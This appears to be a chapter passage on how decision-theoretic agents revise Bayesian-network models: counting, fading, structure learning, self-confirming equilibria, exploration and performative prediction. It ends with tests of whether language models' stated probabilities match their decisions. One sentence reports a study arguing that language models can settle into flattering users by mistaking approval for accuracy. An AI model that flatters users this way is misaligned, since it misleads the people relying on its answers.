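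Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as evidence and conditioning on it. If true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and an estimate has an error variance of v, the adjusted estimate is the original divided by 1 + v. An estimate of 2 with an error variance of 4 becomes 0.4, and an estimate of 1 with an error variance of 0.25 becomes 0.8. The agent should now prefer the second option, even though its original estimate was lower, because that estimate is more reliable. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the adjustment does not change the ranking and only lowers the agent's expectations.

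Ben-Haim objects that the agent needs to know how true values vary and how large its errors are. An agent that has made many similar decisions can estimate both from its records of what it expected and what it got. For a decision unlike any before, the agent has to guess both to adjust its estimates, though leaving the estimates unadjusted amounts to guessing that they contain no error.

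## Revising the model and the behaviour

After seeing an outcome, the agent can revise its model to different extents. The smallest revision is to its beliefs about the present case. If the agent sees at noon that the day is dry, it conditions on that and no longer considers the risk of getting wet. A larger revision changes numbers in the tables, such as the probability of rain after a rainy forecast. The largest changes the graph itself, by adding or removing arrows or variables. Provan (2013), in *Dynamic Network Updating Techniques for Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists much the same steps for a medical model: new probabilities, then a changed graph, then an entirely new model.

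If the tables are fixed, what the agent observes today doesn't change its predictions for tomorrow. When a dry day follows a rainy forecast, the agent still puts the chance of rain after the next rainy forecast at 0.72. To learn from experience, it has to treat the numbers in its tables as uncertain too.

### Why an outcome does not change the utilities

If the agent takes its umbrella and the day is dry, it gets the utility of 20 that its table already lists for that combination. It has learned about the weather, but not about how good a dry day with an umbrella is. If it lowered both its probability of rain and, out of disappointment, the utility of 20, it would count the same dry day twice.

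Learning how good an outcome feels changes the agent's utilities. Suppose the agent carries an umbrella on a dry day for the first time and hardly notices it, so it raises the utility of that outcome from 20 to 70. The probability of rain above which it should take the umbrella falls from 0.533 to 30/(30 + 70) = 0.30. The agent should now also take the umbrella after a cloudy forecast, when the chance of rain is 0.35.

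Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Adaptive Utility*, observe that standard decision theory lets people revise their probabilities when they get new information, but not their utilities. Houlding and Coolen (2011), in *Adaptive utility and trial aversion*, extend the theory to agents whose preferences are uncertain at first. One way to model this is to treat the utility of an outcome as another unknown quantity. Chajewska (2013), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, treats people's utilities this way and uses a database of partial answers, including real ones about prenatal diagnosis, to learn how they vary. What a person says about an outcome is then evidence about their utilities, and the agent can condition on it as usual.

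An agent that could rewrite its utilities freely would normally have no reason to. Suppose it considered raising the utility of a wet day without the umbrella from 0 to 100. It would then never take the umbrella, and that policy has an expected utility of 70 under its present utilities, compared with 77 for its current policy. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) shows that, under some usual assumptions, agents able to modify their utility functions will not choose to do so.

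### Learning a table by counting

Let θ be the true probability of rain after a rainy forecast. The agent's best estimate is 0.72, but it isn't sure. A convenient way to describe its uncertainty is a *beta distribution*, which has a density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. The numbers a and b work like counts of wet and dry days that the agent has already seen. As Heckerman (1996) explains in *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks*, applying Bayes' rule to θ after w wet days in n new cases just adds to these counts:

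P(wet next time) = (a + w) / (a + b + n)

The sum a + b is the *equivalent sample size*, the number of observed cases that would carry as much weight as the agent's prior opinion. For a quantity with more than two values, the *Dirichlet distribution* works the same way, with one count per value. Suppose the wet row of the Forecast table has an equivalent sample size of 30, with counts of 4.5 for sunny, 7.5 for cloudy and 18 for rainy. One more wet day with a cloudy forecast raises the cloudy count to 8.5 and the probability of a cloudy forecast on a wet day from 0.25 to 8.5/31 ≈ 0.27.

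Someone still has to choose the sample size, and Heckerman suggests doing so by imagining future data. If one dry day after a rainy forecast would lower the agent's estimate from 0.72 to 0.69, its prior is equivalent to about 25 cases. If the estimate would fall to 0.65, the prior is equivalent to about 10. In *aHUGIN*, Olesen, Lauritzen and Jensen (2013) describe a program of that name that updates tables by counting and also accepts a range. They interpret "between 0.3 and 0.4, but about 0.35" as a mean of 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.05, which is equivalent to 90 cases. In *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems*, Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues (1993) also start from subjective probabilities and update them as data on a series of cases come in.

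Counting is this simple only under several assumptions:

- The true probabilities stay the same from case to case, and the cases are independent once those probabilities are fixed.
- The agent observes every variable in every case.
- What it learns about one row of a table tells it nothing about any other row or table.

The last assumption, *parameter independence*, is often doubtful. If a station has become unreliable on wet days, it has probably become unreliable on dry ones too. The beta distribution can also have the wrong shape. Heckerman's example is a thumbtack that may have come from a magic shop and is probably weighted heavily one way or the other. A mixture of beta distributions describes that belief better than any single one.

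### Three wet days in ten

Suppose the forecast is rainy on ten days and only three of them are wet. The previous section treated this result as a warning that the model might be wrong. Here the agent keeps its graph and revises the 0.72.

| Prior worth | Counts before (wet, dry) | Chance of rain afterwards | Take umbrella | Leave umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cases | 18, 7 | 21/35 = 0.60 | 50 | 40 |
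| 10 cases | 7.2, 2.8 | 10.2/20 = 0.51 | 45.5 | 49 |

Two agents start with the same estimate and see the same ten days, but after a rainy forecast the one with the stronger prior still takes its umbrella, while the one with the weaker prior no longer does. The first agent's revised estimate is 0.60, which is above the threshold of 0.533, and the second's is 0.51, which is below it. With these data, an agent stops taking its umbrella after a rainy forecast if its prior is worth fewer than 12.5 cases.

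An agent's belief can therefore change a lot without affecting its decision, and then a small further change can reverse the decision. An observer who sees the agent still carrying its umbrella cannot conclude that it has learned nothing. Heckerman notes that most decisions are not sensitive to small variations in probability.

However, each decision has its own threshold. Suppose the agent has to pay 3 units for the forecast, as in the earlier example. If a quarter of forecasts are still rainy, the forecast is worth 0.25 × (50 − 40) = 2.5 to the agent that believes 0.60. This is less than the price, so the agent should stop buying forecasts, even though it would still act on a rainy forecast it heard for free.

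The original tables don't contain the 0.72, because the arrow runs from Weather to Forecast. The agent can reverse the arrow and update the new table, or it can keep the arrow and count wet days and forecasts separately. Both methods give 0.60 if the prior counts describe the same 100 imaginary days, of which 25 had rainy forecasts. But an agent that keeps the arrow has to record every day, because if it counted only the days with rainy forecasts, it would come to think nearly all forecasts are rainy.

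### Days that the agent sees only in part

Sometimes the agent hears a rainy forecast but never finds out whether it rained. Using *fractional updating* in these cases makes the agent too confident in its estimate. This shortcut splits the missing case according to the current probabilities, adding 0.72 of a wet day and 0.28 of a dry one. The estimate correctly stays at 0.72, but the sample size rises by one because the agent counts its own guess as an observation. After 100 such days, a prior worth 25 cases would appear to be worth 125, and then observing three wet days in ten would lower the estimate only to 0.69.

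The exact answer is a mixture of distributions, one for each way of filling in the missing values, so the mixture can grow exponentially with the number of incomplete cases. aHUGIN replaces it with a single Dirichlet distribution that has the same means, and picks the sample size that gives the right average variance. If the agent learns nothing about the weather, the sample size stays at 25. If it sees damp pavements in the evening and is 90 percent sure that it rained, the estimate rises to 0.727 and the sample size to about 25.5, so that day counts as only about half a case.

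Olesen and colleagues tested the program on a small fictitious network for chest diseases, with 36 experiments of 10,000 simulated cases each. With complete data, the tables reached the correct values quickly, and the starting values stopped mattering after a few hundred cases. In other experiments, the program was given only whether patients had visited Asia, smoked, had a positive X-ray and were short of breath. It learned correctly how often smokers were short of breath. But it overestimated how many smokers had bronchitis and underestimated how often bronchitis alone causes breathlessness, and these errors offset each other. An agent can therefore predict its observations well even when its tables for hidden variables are wrong, which matters if it is choosing a treatment for bronchitis.

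### Forgetting old cases

As counts accumulate, each new case has less effect, which is useful in a stable world but slows the agent's adjustment to change. Suppose the agent's estimate of 0.72 is based on 1,000 rainy forecasts when the station becomes the cautious one described earlier, for which the true figure is 0.46. If all cases count equally, the estimate will take about 2,600 more rainy forecasts to fall below 0.533, or about 18 years at the rate the cautious station issues them.

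aHUGIN's remedy is *fading*. Before adding each new case, it multiplies the old counts by a factor q slightly below 1, so that a sample size of s becomes qs + 1. In the long run the sample size cannot exceed 1/(1 − q). With q = 0.99 the limit is 100 cases, and an agent already at that limit would drop below the threshold after about 130 rainy forecasts, or eleven months. In exchange, its estimate never settles, and typically strays from the truth by 0.03 or 0.04 even when nothing is changing.

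Olesen and colleagues ran experiments in which the share of smokers declined over time. Without fading, the program adapted more and more slowly. With its memory limited to 1,000 cases, it tracked the decline almost correctly, and with a limit of 100 it tracked the decline with larger fluctuations. The short memory also caused errors when data were missing. With a limit of 100, the program's estimates implied that every patient with bronchitis was short of breath.

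Madsen, Olesen and colleagues (2022), in *Online Updating of Conditional Linear Gaussian Bayesian Networks*, extend the method to continuous quantities to predict how many patients are waiting in a Danish emergency department. In a toy example where the number waiting suddenly rose by five, the average error was 6.4 without updating, 5.08 with updating, and 4.53 with updating and a fading factor of 0.9. The example was built to contain a shift, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how much fading helps in a real hospital.

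### Changing the arrows

Updating the counts can't add an arrow that is missing from the graph. In principle, the agent can treat the graph itself as uncertain, give each candidate graph a prior probability and apply Bayes' rule. It finds the probability of the data under each graph by taking the cases in order, calculating the probability of each one from the counts so far, updating the counts after each case and multiplying the results.

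In the earlier example of three wet days in ten, suppose the rival graph has no arrow between Weather and Forecast, so its chance of rain is always 0.3. With the 0.72 fixed, the data were 44 times as probable under the rival as under the graph with the arrow. With a prior worth 25 cases, the factor is only 18, because the agent updates the table during the ten days. An agent that was 99 percent sure of the arrow should now give the rival a probability of 15 percent. Weighting the two graphs' predictions by their probabilities gives a chance of rain of 0.85 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.555, so the agent still takes the umbrella. An agent that was only 90 percent sure of the arrow gets 0.40 and leaves the umbrella behind.

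With many variables, there are too many graphs to average over them all. Heckerman describes two alternatives: picking one good graph and treating it as correct, or averaging over a few. In experiments he cites, predictions from a single well-chosen graph were often accurate.

Picking one graph becomes risky if the agent then discards its data. Friedman and Goldszmidt (2013), in *Sequential Update of Bayesian Network Structure*, give an example with two correlated variables. After 50 cases the evidence is weak, so the learner chooses the graph without an arrow. To save memory, it replaces the 50 cases with that graph and its tables, which keep no trace of the correlation. The next 50 cases are also too few to justify an arrow alone. All 100 together might have been enough, but the learner now has what looks like 50 cases of evidence against the arrow.

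Friedman and Goldszmidt tested this on data from two known networks, with 37 and 26 variables. They compared three learners that reconsidered the graph after every 100, 400 or 800 cases.

| What the learner keeps | Quality of its predictions | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| every past case | best | keeps growing |
| only its current model | improves, then locks in | constant |
| counts for the current graph and its near neighbours | approaches the best, more slowly | levels off |

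The learner that kept only its current model stopped adapting once that model counted for more than about 5k cases. With k = 100, its predictions then got worse. The compromise in the last row works because graphs that differ by one arrow share most of their counts, so the learner can keep considering the alternatives while storing little extra. The umbrella agent can easily store every day's data, so it need never have this problem. The problem is more serious for a monitoring system that runs for years.

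These data came from networks that never changed. *Adapting Bayes Network Structures to Non-stationary Domains* (Nielsen and Nielsen, 2008) deals with sudden changes, such as when a factory replaces a component with one of another make. The method calculates the conflict measure from the previous section separately for each variable and checks for a rise over the latest k cases. It then relearns only the arrows around the affected variables, because relearning everything from k cases would discard sound knowledge about the parts that hadn't changed. For gradual wear, Nielsen and Nielsen think it is probably better to adjust the tables and keep the graph unchanged.

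### Adding variables

Some surprises involve something the model doesn't contain. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes a farmer whose barley comes out deformed despite good seed and fertiliser. A neighbour explains that a fungus is responsible and that fungicide would prevent it. The farmer's model then needs a new chance variable, a new action, new arrows and a utility function that accounts for fungus.

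Their simulated agent detects such gaps by comparing cases. If two cases agree on every variable it knows about but bring different rewards, some variable must be missing. The umbrella agent would detect a gap if it took the umbrella on two dry days and got a utility of 20 on one and 70 on the other, perhaps because it had shopping to carry on one of them. The agent then asks an expert what it has overlooked, adds as little as the evidence requires, and keeps as much of the old model as it can. It can't observe the new variable in past cases. In simulations it converged on the best policy even when it started unaware of variables that mattered, but its expert was always honest and correct.

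A modeller can also split a value that has become too coarse. Provan's example is abdominal pain, which suggests appendicitis when it is on the lower right but not when it is on the lower left. Until new data arrive, the finer probabilities should add up to the old ones. Suppose the agent splits "wet" into drizzle (0.2) and downpour (0.1), and a rainy forecast comes before 50 percent of drizzles and 80 percent of downpours. The probabilities of a drizzle with a rainy forecast (0.1) and a downpour with a rainy forecast (0.08) add up to the 0.18 the agent already had for a wet day with a rainy forecast.

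The utility table also needs new entries, and the rules of probability don't supply them. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers the extreme case, in which an agent replaces its whole description of the world and its old goal no longer has a clear meaning. Hibbard suggests stating utilities as specifications that the agent matches to structures in whatever model it learns, but concedes that this requires prior assumptions about the environment and won't work in every environment. For drizzle and downpour, the agent only has to consider how much it minds each.

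### Replanning or keeping a policy

Once the agent has revised its tables, it runs the same maximum expected utility calculation on the new numbers. It can do this after every outcome or keep a fixed policy such as "take the umbrella only after a rainy forecast". If the station turns cautious, the agent loses about 4 units a day on average for as long as it keeps the fixed policy.

Replanning has the opposite risk, that an unlucky run will lead the agent to abandon a good policy. Suppose 0.72 was right all along and the agent with the weaker prior has stopped taking its umbrella. It now loses an average of 28 units of utility on each rainy forecast. But it sees the weather whether or not it has its umbrella, and after about three more rainy forecasts its estimate should be back above the threshold. Mistakes also matter little when the true probability is near the threshold of 0.533, since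 the wrong action lowers expected utility by 150 times the distance between them.

The contrast is less sharp if the policy can refer to past outcomes. The agent with the weaker prior could decide in advance to keep taking the umbrella if rain follows at least four of the first ten rainy forecasts. With the stronger prior, one rainy day in those ten would be enough. An agent that follows such a plan exactly takes the same actions as it would if it replanned at that point. But the plan can't include a response to a variable that the agent hasn't thought of.

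Calculations on large models take time, and Nielsen and Nielsen point out that people who rely on a network may have to inspect it and replan whenever it changes. Provan therefore proposes revising a model only when new probabilities would change the best decision. As written, however, Provan's test compares a rival action's new expected utility with the *old* expected utility of the current action. In the umbrella example, it would compare 49 for leaving the umbrella with the original 56 for taking it, so the agent would not revise the model. The agent needs the new figures for both actions, 49 for leaving the umbrella and 45.5 for taking it, to see that its choice should change.

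An agent that expects to replan should also allow for what today's action will teach it. In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), the value of an action has two parts:

value of a = expected utility today + δ × expected utility of tomorrow's best action, after updating

where δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future. The umbrella agent with a free forecast learns the same thing whatever it does, so the second part is equal for both actions and it can ignore it. If it has to pay for forecasts, the second part can favour buying one that isn't worth its price today, because an agent that stops buying may never find out that the station has improved.

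## Errors the agent's own actions keep hidden

The umbrella agent finds out whether it rained even when it leaves the umbrella at home, so it can check its forecast table every day. Many agents see only the outcome of the action they took, so they learn nothing directly about any action they rejected.

The doctor who misread the treatment records expects 70 percent of patients to recover without the treatment and 58 percent with it, and so stops treating. In fact, only 55 percent of untreated patients recover. After 100 patients, the doctor has seen about 55 recoveries instead of the expected 70, a gap of more than three standard deviations, so the 70 percent estimate is clearly wrong. But these results can't show that treating everyone would have brought the recovery rate to 70 percent, because the doctor treated nobody.

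If the doctor updates the estimate by counting, it will eventually fall below 0.58. This takes about 400 new patients if the old records count as 100 untreated ones. Treating then looks better, so the doctor tries it again and learns how well it works. Now suppose the treatment also has side effects, which the doctor considers as bad as a 5-point drop in the recovery rate. Treating then seems to be worth 0.53, less than the 0.55 from not treating, so the doctor keeps withholding it. Every prediction the doctor can test is now right, but the decision is still wrong because treating is really worth 0.65.

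Treating some patients at random would expose the error, because severity would then not influence who gets the treatment. Records from a hospital that treats everyone would also expose it. More records of the old kind would not help, because they would still show 58 percent.

### Beliefs that an action never tests

In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø ask when an agent's best action produces no evidence against the beliefs that led to it. Their agent is unsure which causal model is true. In each model, equations determine some variables from the values of others, and background variables change at random from one occasion to the next. The agent knows how the background variables vary and assigns each model a probability. It acts by intervening on a variable, observes some of the results and updates the models' probabilities by Bayes' rule.

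The rule fails if the agent sees something that all its candidates rule out, because it would have to divide by zero. For that case the agent has fallback beliefs, a separate set of probabilities for each group of models that could remain after the evidence. The agent considers such a result impossible until it happens, so the fallback beliefs can't affect its choice beforehand.

An action and a set of beliefs form a *steady state* if they meet two conditions:

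- Given the beliefs, the action is the best choice, counting what the agent expects to learn from it as well as its immediate utility.
- Given how the world really works, no result of the action changes the agent's probabilities for the models.

The agent then repeats the action forever. For example, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day, certain that the sun would not rise otherwise. They expect a utility of 9 with the ritual and 0 without it, so they never skip it, and the sun always rises as predicted. In an influence diagram, their table for Sunrise would have one row for each choice, but they would collect data only on the row for performing the ritual. The predictions in that row are perfect, so no monitor or conflict measure would indicate a problem.

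If the tribe skipped the ritual even once, it would see a sunrise that it thought impossible and fall back on the true model. A neighbouring people with no ritual would also be evidence, unless the tribe decided that its own ritual raised the sun for everyone.

The other example is a well-known story about colonial India, in which a governor pays a bounty for dead cobras. The governor expects people to hunt the snakes and does not consider that they might breed them. In the model, each unit of snakes lowers utility by 2, and paying the bounty lowers it by 1.

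| Choice | Snakes | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| no bounty, predicted and actual | 1 | −2 |
| bounty, predicted | 0 | −1 |
| bounty, actual | 2 | −5 |

The governor introduces the bounty, and the number of snakes rises to a level the model ruled out. The fallback beliefs happen to include the true model, so the governor withdraws the bounty and reaches a steady state at −2. A real governor might well fall back on another wrong explanation.

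The governor was too optimistic about the bounty and learned this by trying it. The tribe is too pessimistic about skipping the ritual, so it never skips it and never learns that it is wrong. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore tend to discover its optimistic errors but not its pessimistic ones.

### When every candidate model is false

If nothing is random and the true model is at least among the agent's fallback beliefs, the agent always reaches a steady state, because each change of belief rules out at least one of finitely many models. With randomness, it may never reach one. In the third example from *Unintended Consequences*, an agent repeatedly chooses left or right and considers only two models, both false.

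| Model | Chance that right succeeds | Chance that left succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| "right is better" | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "left is better" | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| the truth | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the agent keeps choosing right. It succeeds half the time, as "left is better" predicts, so it comes to believe that model and switches to left. Left also succeeds half the time, as "right is better" predicts, so it switches back. Each success multiplies the odds that the current action is better by 1.5, and each failure halves them. A success and a failure together reduce the odds to three-quarters of what they were, so neither model stays ahead for good. The agent never discards either model, because both allow successes and failures with either action.

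Switching doesn't lower the agent's success rate, since the actions are equally good. But the agent always expects to succeed with a probability of at least 0.625, while its true rate is 0.5. Counting successes would usually reveal the error within a few dozen tries. Conditioning can't reveal it, because it only compares the two models with each other.

Economists have a general theory of such agents. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, build on a 1966 result by the statistician Robert Berk. If none of the candidate models is true, an agent that keeps conditioning usually comes to believe whichever candidate is closest to the truth. Esponda and Pouzo measure the distance in a way that depends on the agent's own behaviour:

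K(θ) = Σₐ σ(a) × Σᵧ Q(y | a) × log [Q(y | a) / Q_θ(y | a)]

Here σ(a) is the share of the time the agent takes action a, Q gives the true probabilities of the outcomes y, and Q_θ gives those of candidate θ. The inner sum is how much worse the candidate's logarithmic score is than the truth's, on average, when the agent takes action a. An action the agent never takes has zero weight, so the full sum is the same however wrong the candidate is about it.

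In a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, the agent believes only in candidates with the smallest K, and every action it takes is best given those beliefs. The ritual is an example of such an equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles into a Berk–Nash equilibrium. In the left-or-right problem, the only equilibrium is to choose each action half the time, because then both models fit equally well and the agent has no reason to prefer either action. The agent never deliberately randomises, but its long-run frequencies match the equilibrium. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) shows that frequencies often settle even when actions don't, but also gives examples in which neither settles.

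For those cases, *Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025) identifies a set that contains every action the agent keeps returning to. Each action in the set is optimal under some belief that best fits the outcomes produced by actions in the set. If the set contains only one action, the agent almost surely ends up taking it.

### Errors that do and do not show in the totals

The tribe is wrong only about an action it never takes. Economists call this a *self-confirming equilibrium*. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent can also be wrong about the actions it does take, as long as no other candidate fits better. Esponda and Pouzo's main example is a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one. The monopolist believes average sales follow a straight line, a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The line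 through the true averages has a = 42 and b = 4, so it isn't a candidate.

If the monopolist always charged 2, the best-fitting line would predict sales of 10 at the high price. That would bring in 100, compared with 68 at the low price, so the monopolist would switch to the high price. After a long time at the high price, every best-fitting line would predict more revenue at the low price. In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges 10 once in every 36 periods and believes that a = 40 and b = 10/3.

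| Price | Expected sales | Actual average sales | Expected revenue | Actual average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3 | 34 | 66.7 | 68 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 2 | 66.7 | 20 |

The monopolist expects a revenue of 2,400 over 36 periods and earns that on average, so a check on total revenue would reveal no error, even though always charging 2 would bring in 2,448. A separate check for each price would reveal the error at once. The agents in Esponda and Pouzo's theory don't run such checks. In *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), Esponda and Pouzo say that the theory takes the candidate models as given and that its agents never consider that all of them might be wrong. This assumption fits people who don't recognise their own bias better than it fits a careful modeller.

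Another of their examples passes even the separate checks. A worker produces (ability + effort) × return, plus random noise, and wants to know the return. The true ability and return are both 1, but the worker is sure of having an ability of 2. An effort of e subtracts e²/2 from the worker's payoff, so the best effort equals the return. The worker starts with the correct return of 1, makes an effort of 1 and produces 2 on average. An ability of 2 should have led to an output of 3, so the worker concludes that the return is only 2/3 and makes less effort.

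If the worker keeps re-estimating the return from recent output, the estimate settles at about 0.618. At an effort of 0.618, predicted and actual output are both 1.618, so the worker's estimate has become less accurate and the output seems to confirm it. The worker could find the error by deliberately comparing two levels of effort. Raising effort from 0.618 back to 1 increases output by 0.38, but the worker's model predicts an increase of only 0.24.

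*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory to language models and argues that a model that confuses users' approval with accuracy can settle into flattering them.

### When exploring is worth its cost

*Exploring* means taking an action that looks worse now to learn something useful for later. The doctor in the example with side effects could explore by treating some patients. Suppose the doctor thinks the recovery rate with treatment has a 20 percent chance of being 0.70 and an 80 percent chance of being 0.55, which averages to the 0.58 from the records. Treating a patient then lowers expected utility by 0.02, from 0.55 to 0.53. If the true rate is 0.70, switching to treatment raises expected utility by 0.10 for every later patient.

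A trial on 100 patients therefore loses the equivalent of 2 recoveries. If it settled the question, the expected gain over the next 1,000 patients would be 0.2 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 20 recoveries. With fewer than 100 patients still to come, the expected gain would be smaller than the loss.

A doctor who is certain of the 0.58 expects the same loss of 2 and no gain, since no result could change that figure. The two doctors make the same prediction for the next treated patient, but only the one who has doubts has a reason to run the trial. Caring more about the future makes no difference to the one who is certain. Esponda and Pouzo prove more generally that if the behaviour of an agent that plans ahead has settled, and all its best-fitting models agree about the actions it takes, then it does what it would do if it cared only about today.

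An agent can doubt its estimates and still never discover such an error. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) studies agents that always take the action with the best current estimate. Suppose such an agent tries each of two actions once, and the better one fails while the other succeeds. The agent's average for the better action stays at zero and its average for the other stays above zero, so it never tries the better action again.

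Slivkins and colleagues trace the problem to a *decoy*, a false model that correctly predicts the value of the action it recommends, even though a better action is available. The doctor's belief that treatment gives 0.58 is a decoy, because it recommends withholding treatment, which yields exactly the predicted 0.55. They assume finitely many candidate models, one of them true. If there is a decoy and the agent starts with one trial of each action, it has some chance, possibly very small, of getting stuck forever, so its expected losses grow in proportion to time. If there is no decoy, its expected losses grow only with the logarithm of time.

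Exploration is unnecessary when the outcome of one action reveals enough about the others. For example, if an agent knows that the success rates of two actions add up to 1, it can learn both by taking either. Varied cases can also help, because an agent with good reasons to treat some patients and not others will collect data on both actions. Otherwise, the agent has to explore, and some people will get an action that it expects to be worse for them. Slivkins and colleagues note that this may be unfair to them, since the benefits go mainly to those who come later.

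An agent might also suspect that something is missing from all its models without knowing what. *Unintended Consequences* represents this with two extra numbers, the probability ξ that an action will produce a result the agent can't explain, and the value v* of such a discovery:

value of a = ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × ordinary value of a

Suppose the tribe discounts each later day by a factor of 0.9, so that performing the ritual for ever is worth 90. Skipping it once seems to cost a day's utility, which leaves 81. If the tribe values a discovery at 100 and thinks that only skipping could bring one, it should skip the ritual if the chance of a surprise is above 9/19, or about 47 percent, which is a lot of doubt for a tribe whose predictions have never failed. Such suspicion is more likely to change an agent's behaviour when its known options are poor. The agent also has to guess both the chance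 of a surprise and the value of a discovery, because it can't get either from its models or data.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A traffic forecast, unlike a weather forecast, can change what it predicts. If drivers avoid a road because of a predicted jam, the jam may not happen. Researchers call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a predictive model as an intervention. In an influence diagram, the published prediction becomes a decision node with an arrow to the outcome.

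According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this influence made reliable economic forecasts impossible. Others replied that a forecast can allow for its own effect, provided the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Suppose announcing a probability p of a jam makes the true probability 0.9 − 0.5p. Announcing 0.9 lowers the chance to 0.45, so the forecast is badly wrong, but announcing 0.6 produces a chance of exactly 0.6.

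A forecaster can find this value by trial and error. After announcing a 0.9 chance of a jam and observing a frequency of 0.45, it announces 0.45 and observes 0.675, then announces 0.675 and observes about 0.56, gradually approaching 0.6. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the basic pattern in the field is this cycle of fitting a model, using it and finding that the data have shifted. The cycle would not converge if each extra percentage point in the forecast lowered the chance of a jam by more than one point, because each announcement would then be further from the balance than the last.

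An accurate forecast may not be the most useful one. If the forecaster cared only about preventing jams, it would do best to announce that a jam was certain. That would lower the chance of a jam to 0.4, at least until drivers stopped believing the forecasts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) also distinguishes the need for accuracy from the wish to steer the outcome. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence the data, but that the resulting predictions are often undesirable.

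### Accurate predictions that harm patients

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe how a hospital could harm patients with a model that keeps predicting well. The hospital has given radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model of six-month survival from its records and decides to treat only the patients who are likely to live longest. These are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing ones. Suppose the survival rates are as follows.

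| Tumour | Prediction, from records of treated patients | Survival under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| slow-growing | 0.6 | 0.6 (treated, with no benefit) |
| fast-growing | 0.4 | 0.2 (untreated) |

A common measure of accuracy, the *AUC*, is the probability that a model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. If the two kinds of tumour are equally common, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 when the hospital starts to use the model. The patients it harms are those it already predicted would die sooner, so their deaths raise its AUC.

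A calibration check would show that survival among patients with fast-growing tumours had fallen from 0.4 to 0.2. But a helpful model also fails this check. If doctors give a drug to everyone with a predicted 0.4 risk of a heart attack and the risk falls to 0.2, the prediction was too high because the drug worked. The AUC would probably fall too, and a hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might withdraw it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple setting with two groups of patients, that if a model is calibrated both before and after its introduction, either the treatments stayed the same or they changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect.

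Retraining can hide the harm altogether. A model fitted to the new records would predict a 0.2 chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. The hospital would go on withholding radiotherapy from them, and 20 percent would survive, as predicted. This would be a steady state much like the tribe's.

Comparing survival before and after the model's introduction can reveal the harm, but other changes in care can distort the comparison. van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a *cluster randomised trial*, which gives randomly chosen carers access to the model and compares their patients' average outcomes with those of other carers' patients. They also advise predicting how each patient would do under each treatment, which is what an influence diagram requires. For fast-growing tumours, that means comparing 0.4 with treatment to 0.2 without it. The hospital would have had to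 get the 0.2 from elsewhere, because it had always treated everyone.

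## Testing whether an agent follows the rule

An observer testing whether an agent maximises expected utility usually sees only the agent's choices. The agent follows the rule if some set of probabilities and utilities accounts for all its choices, but many different sets can account for the same choices.

### Why the same choices fit different agents

Suppose a neighbour sees the umbrella agent take its umbrella after every rainy forecast and leave it at home otherwise. The agent takes the umbrella when

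odds of rain × (gain on a wet day / loss on a dry day) > 1

The agent's choices therefore depend on its beliefs and utilities only through this product. After a rainy forecast, the product is (0.72/0.28) × (70/80) = 2.25. A second agent that gave rain half the odds but gained twice as much from an umbrella on a wet day would have the same product, so it would make the same choice.

| | First agent | Second agent |
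|---|---|---|
| chance of rain before the forecast | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| chance of rain after a rainy forecast | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| gain from the umbrella on a wet day | 70 | 140 |
| loss from the umbrella on a dry day | 80 | 80 |
| chance of rain above which it takes the umbrella | 0.53 | 0.36 |

If both use the same Forecast table, the product is the same for both after every forecast. They will always make the same choice, so the neighbour could never tell them apart by watching what they choose.

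One way around this is to ask the agent for its probability of rain, which assumes that its answer is the probability it acts on. Another is to vary the payoffs. After a cloudy forecast, the first agent would need the neighbour to pay it 27.7 units of utility whatever the weather, or 79.3 units only if it rained, before it took the umbrella. These two payments must have the same expected utility, so the agent's probability of rain is 27.7/79.3 = 0.35. This method assumes that a payment is worth the same to the agent in any weather.

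### Comparing stated probabilities with decisions

Language models are convenient subjects for such tests because researchers can give them the same case many times in fresh conversations. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. For each of 200 cases per task, they asked the model for the probability of the condition and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

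They assumed only that the models' utilities depend on nothing but the decision and the patient's true condition. If utilities could also depend on the evidence, any behaviour would be consistent with the rule. For example, an agent that took its umbrella only after sunny forecasts might enjoy carrying one on those days.

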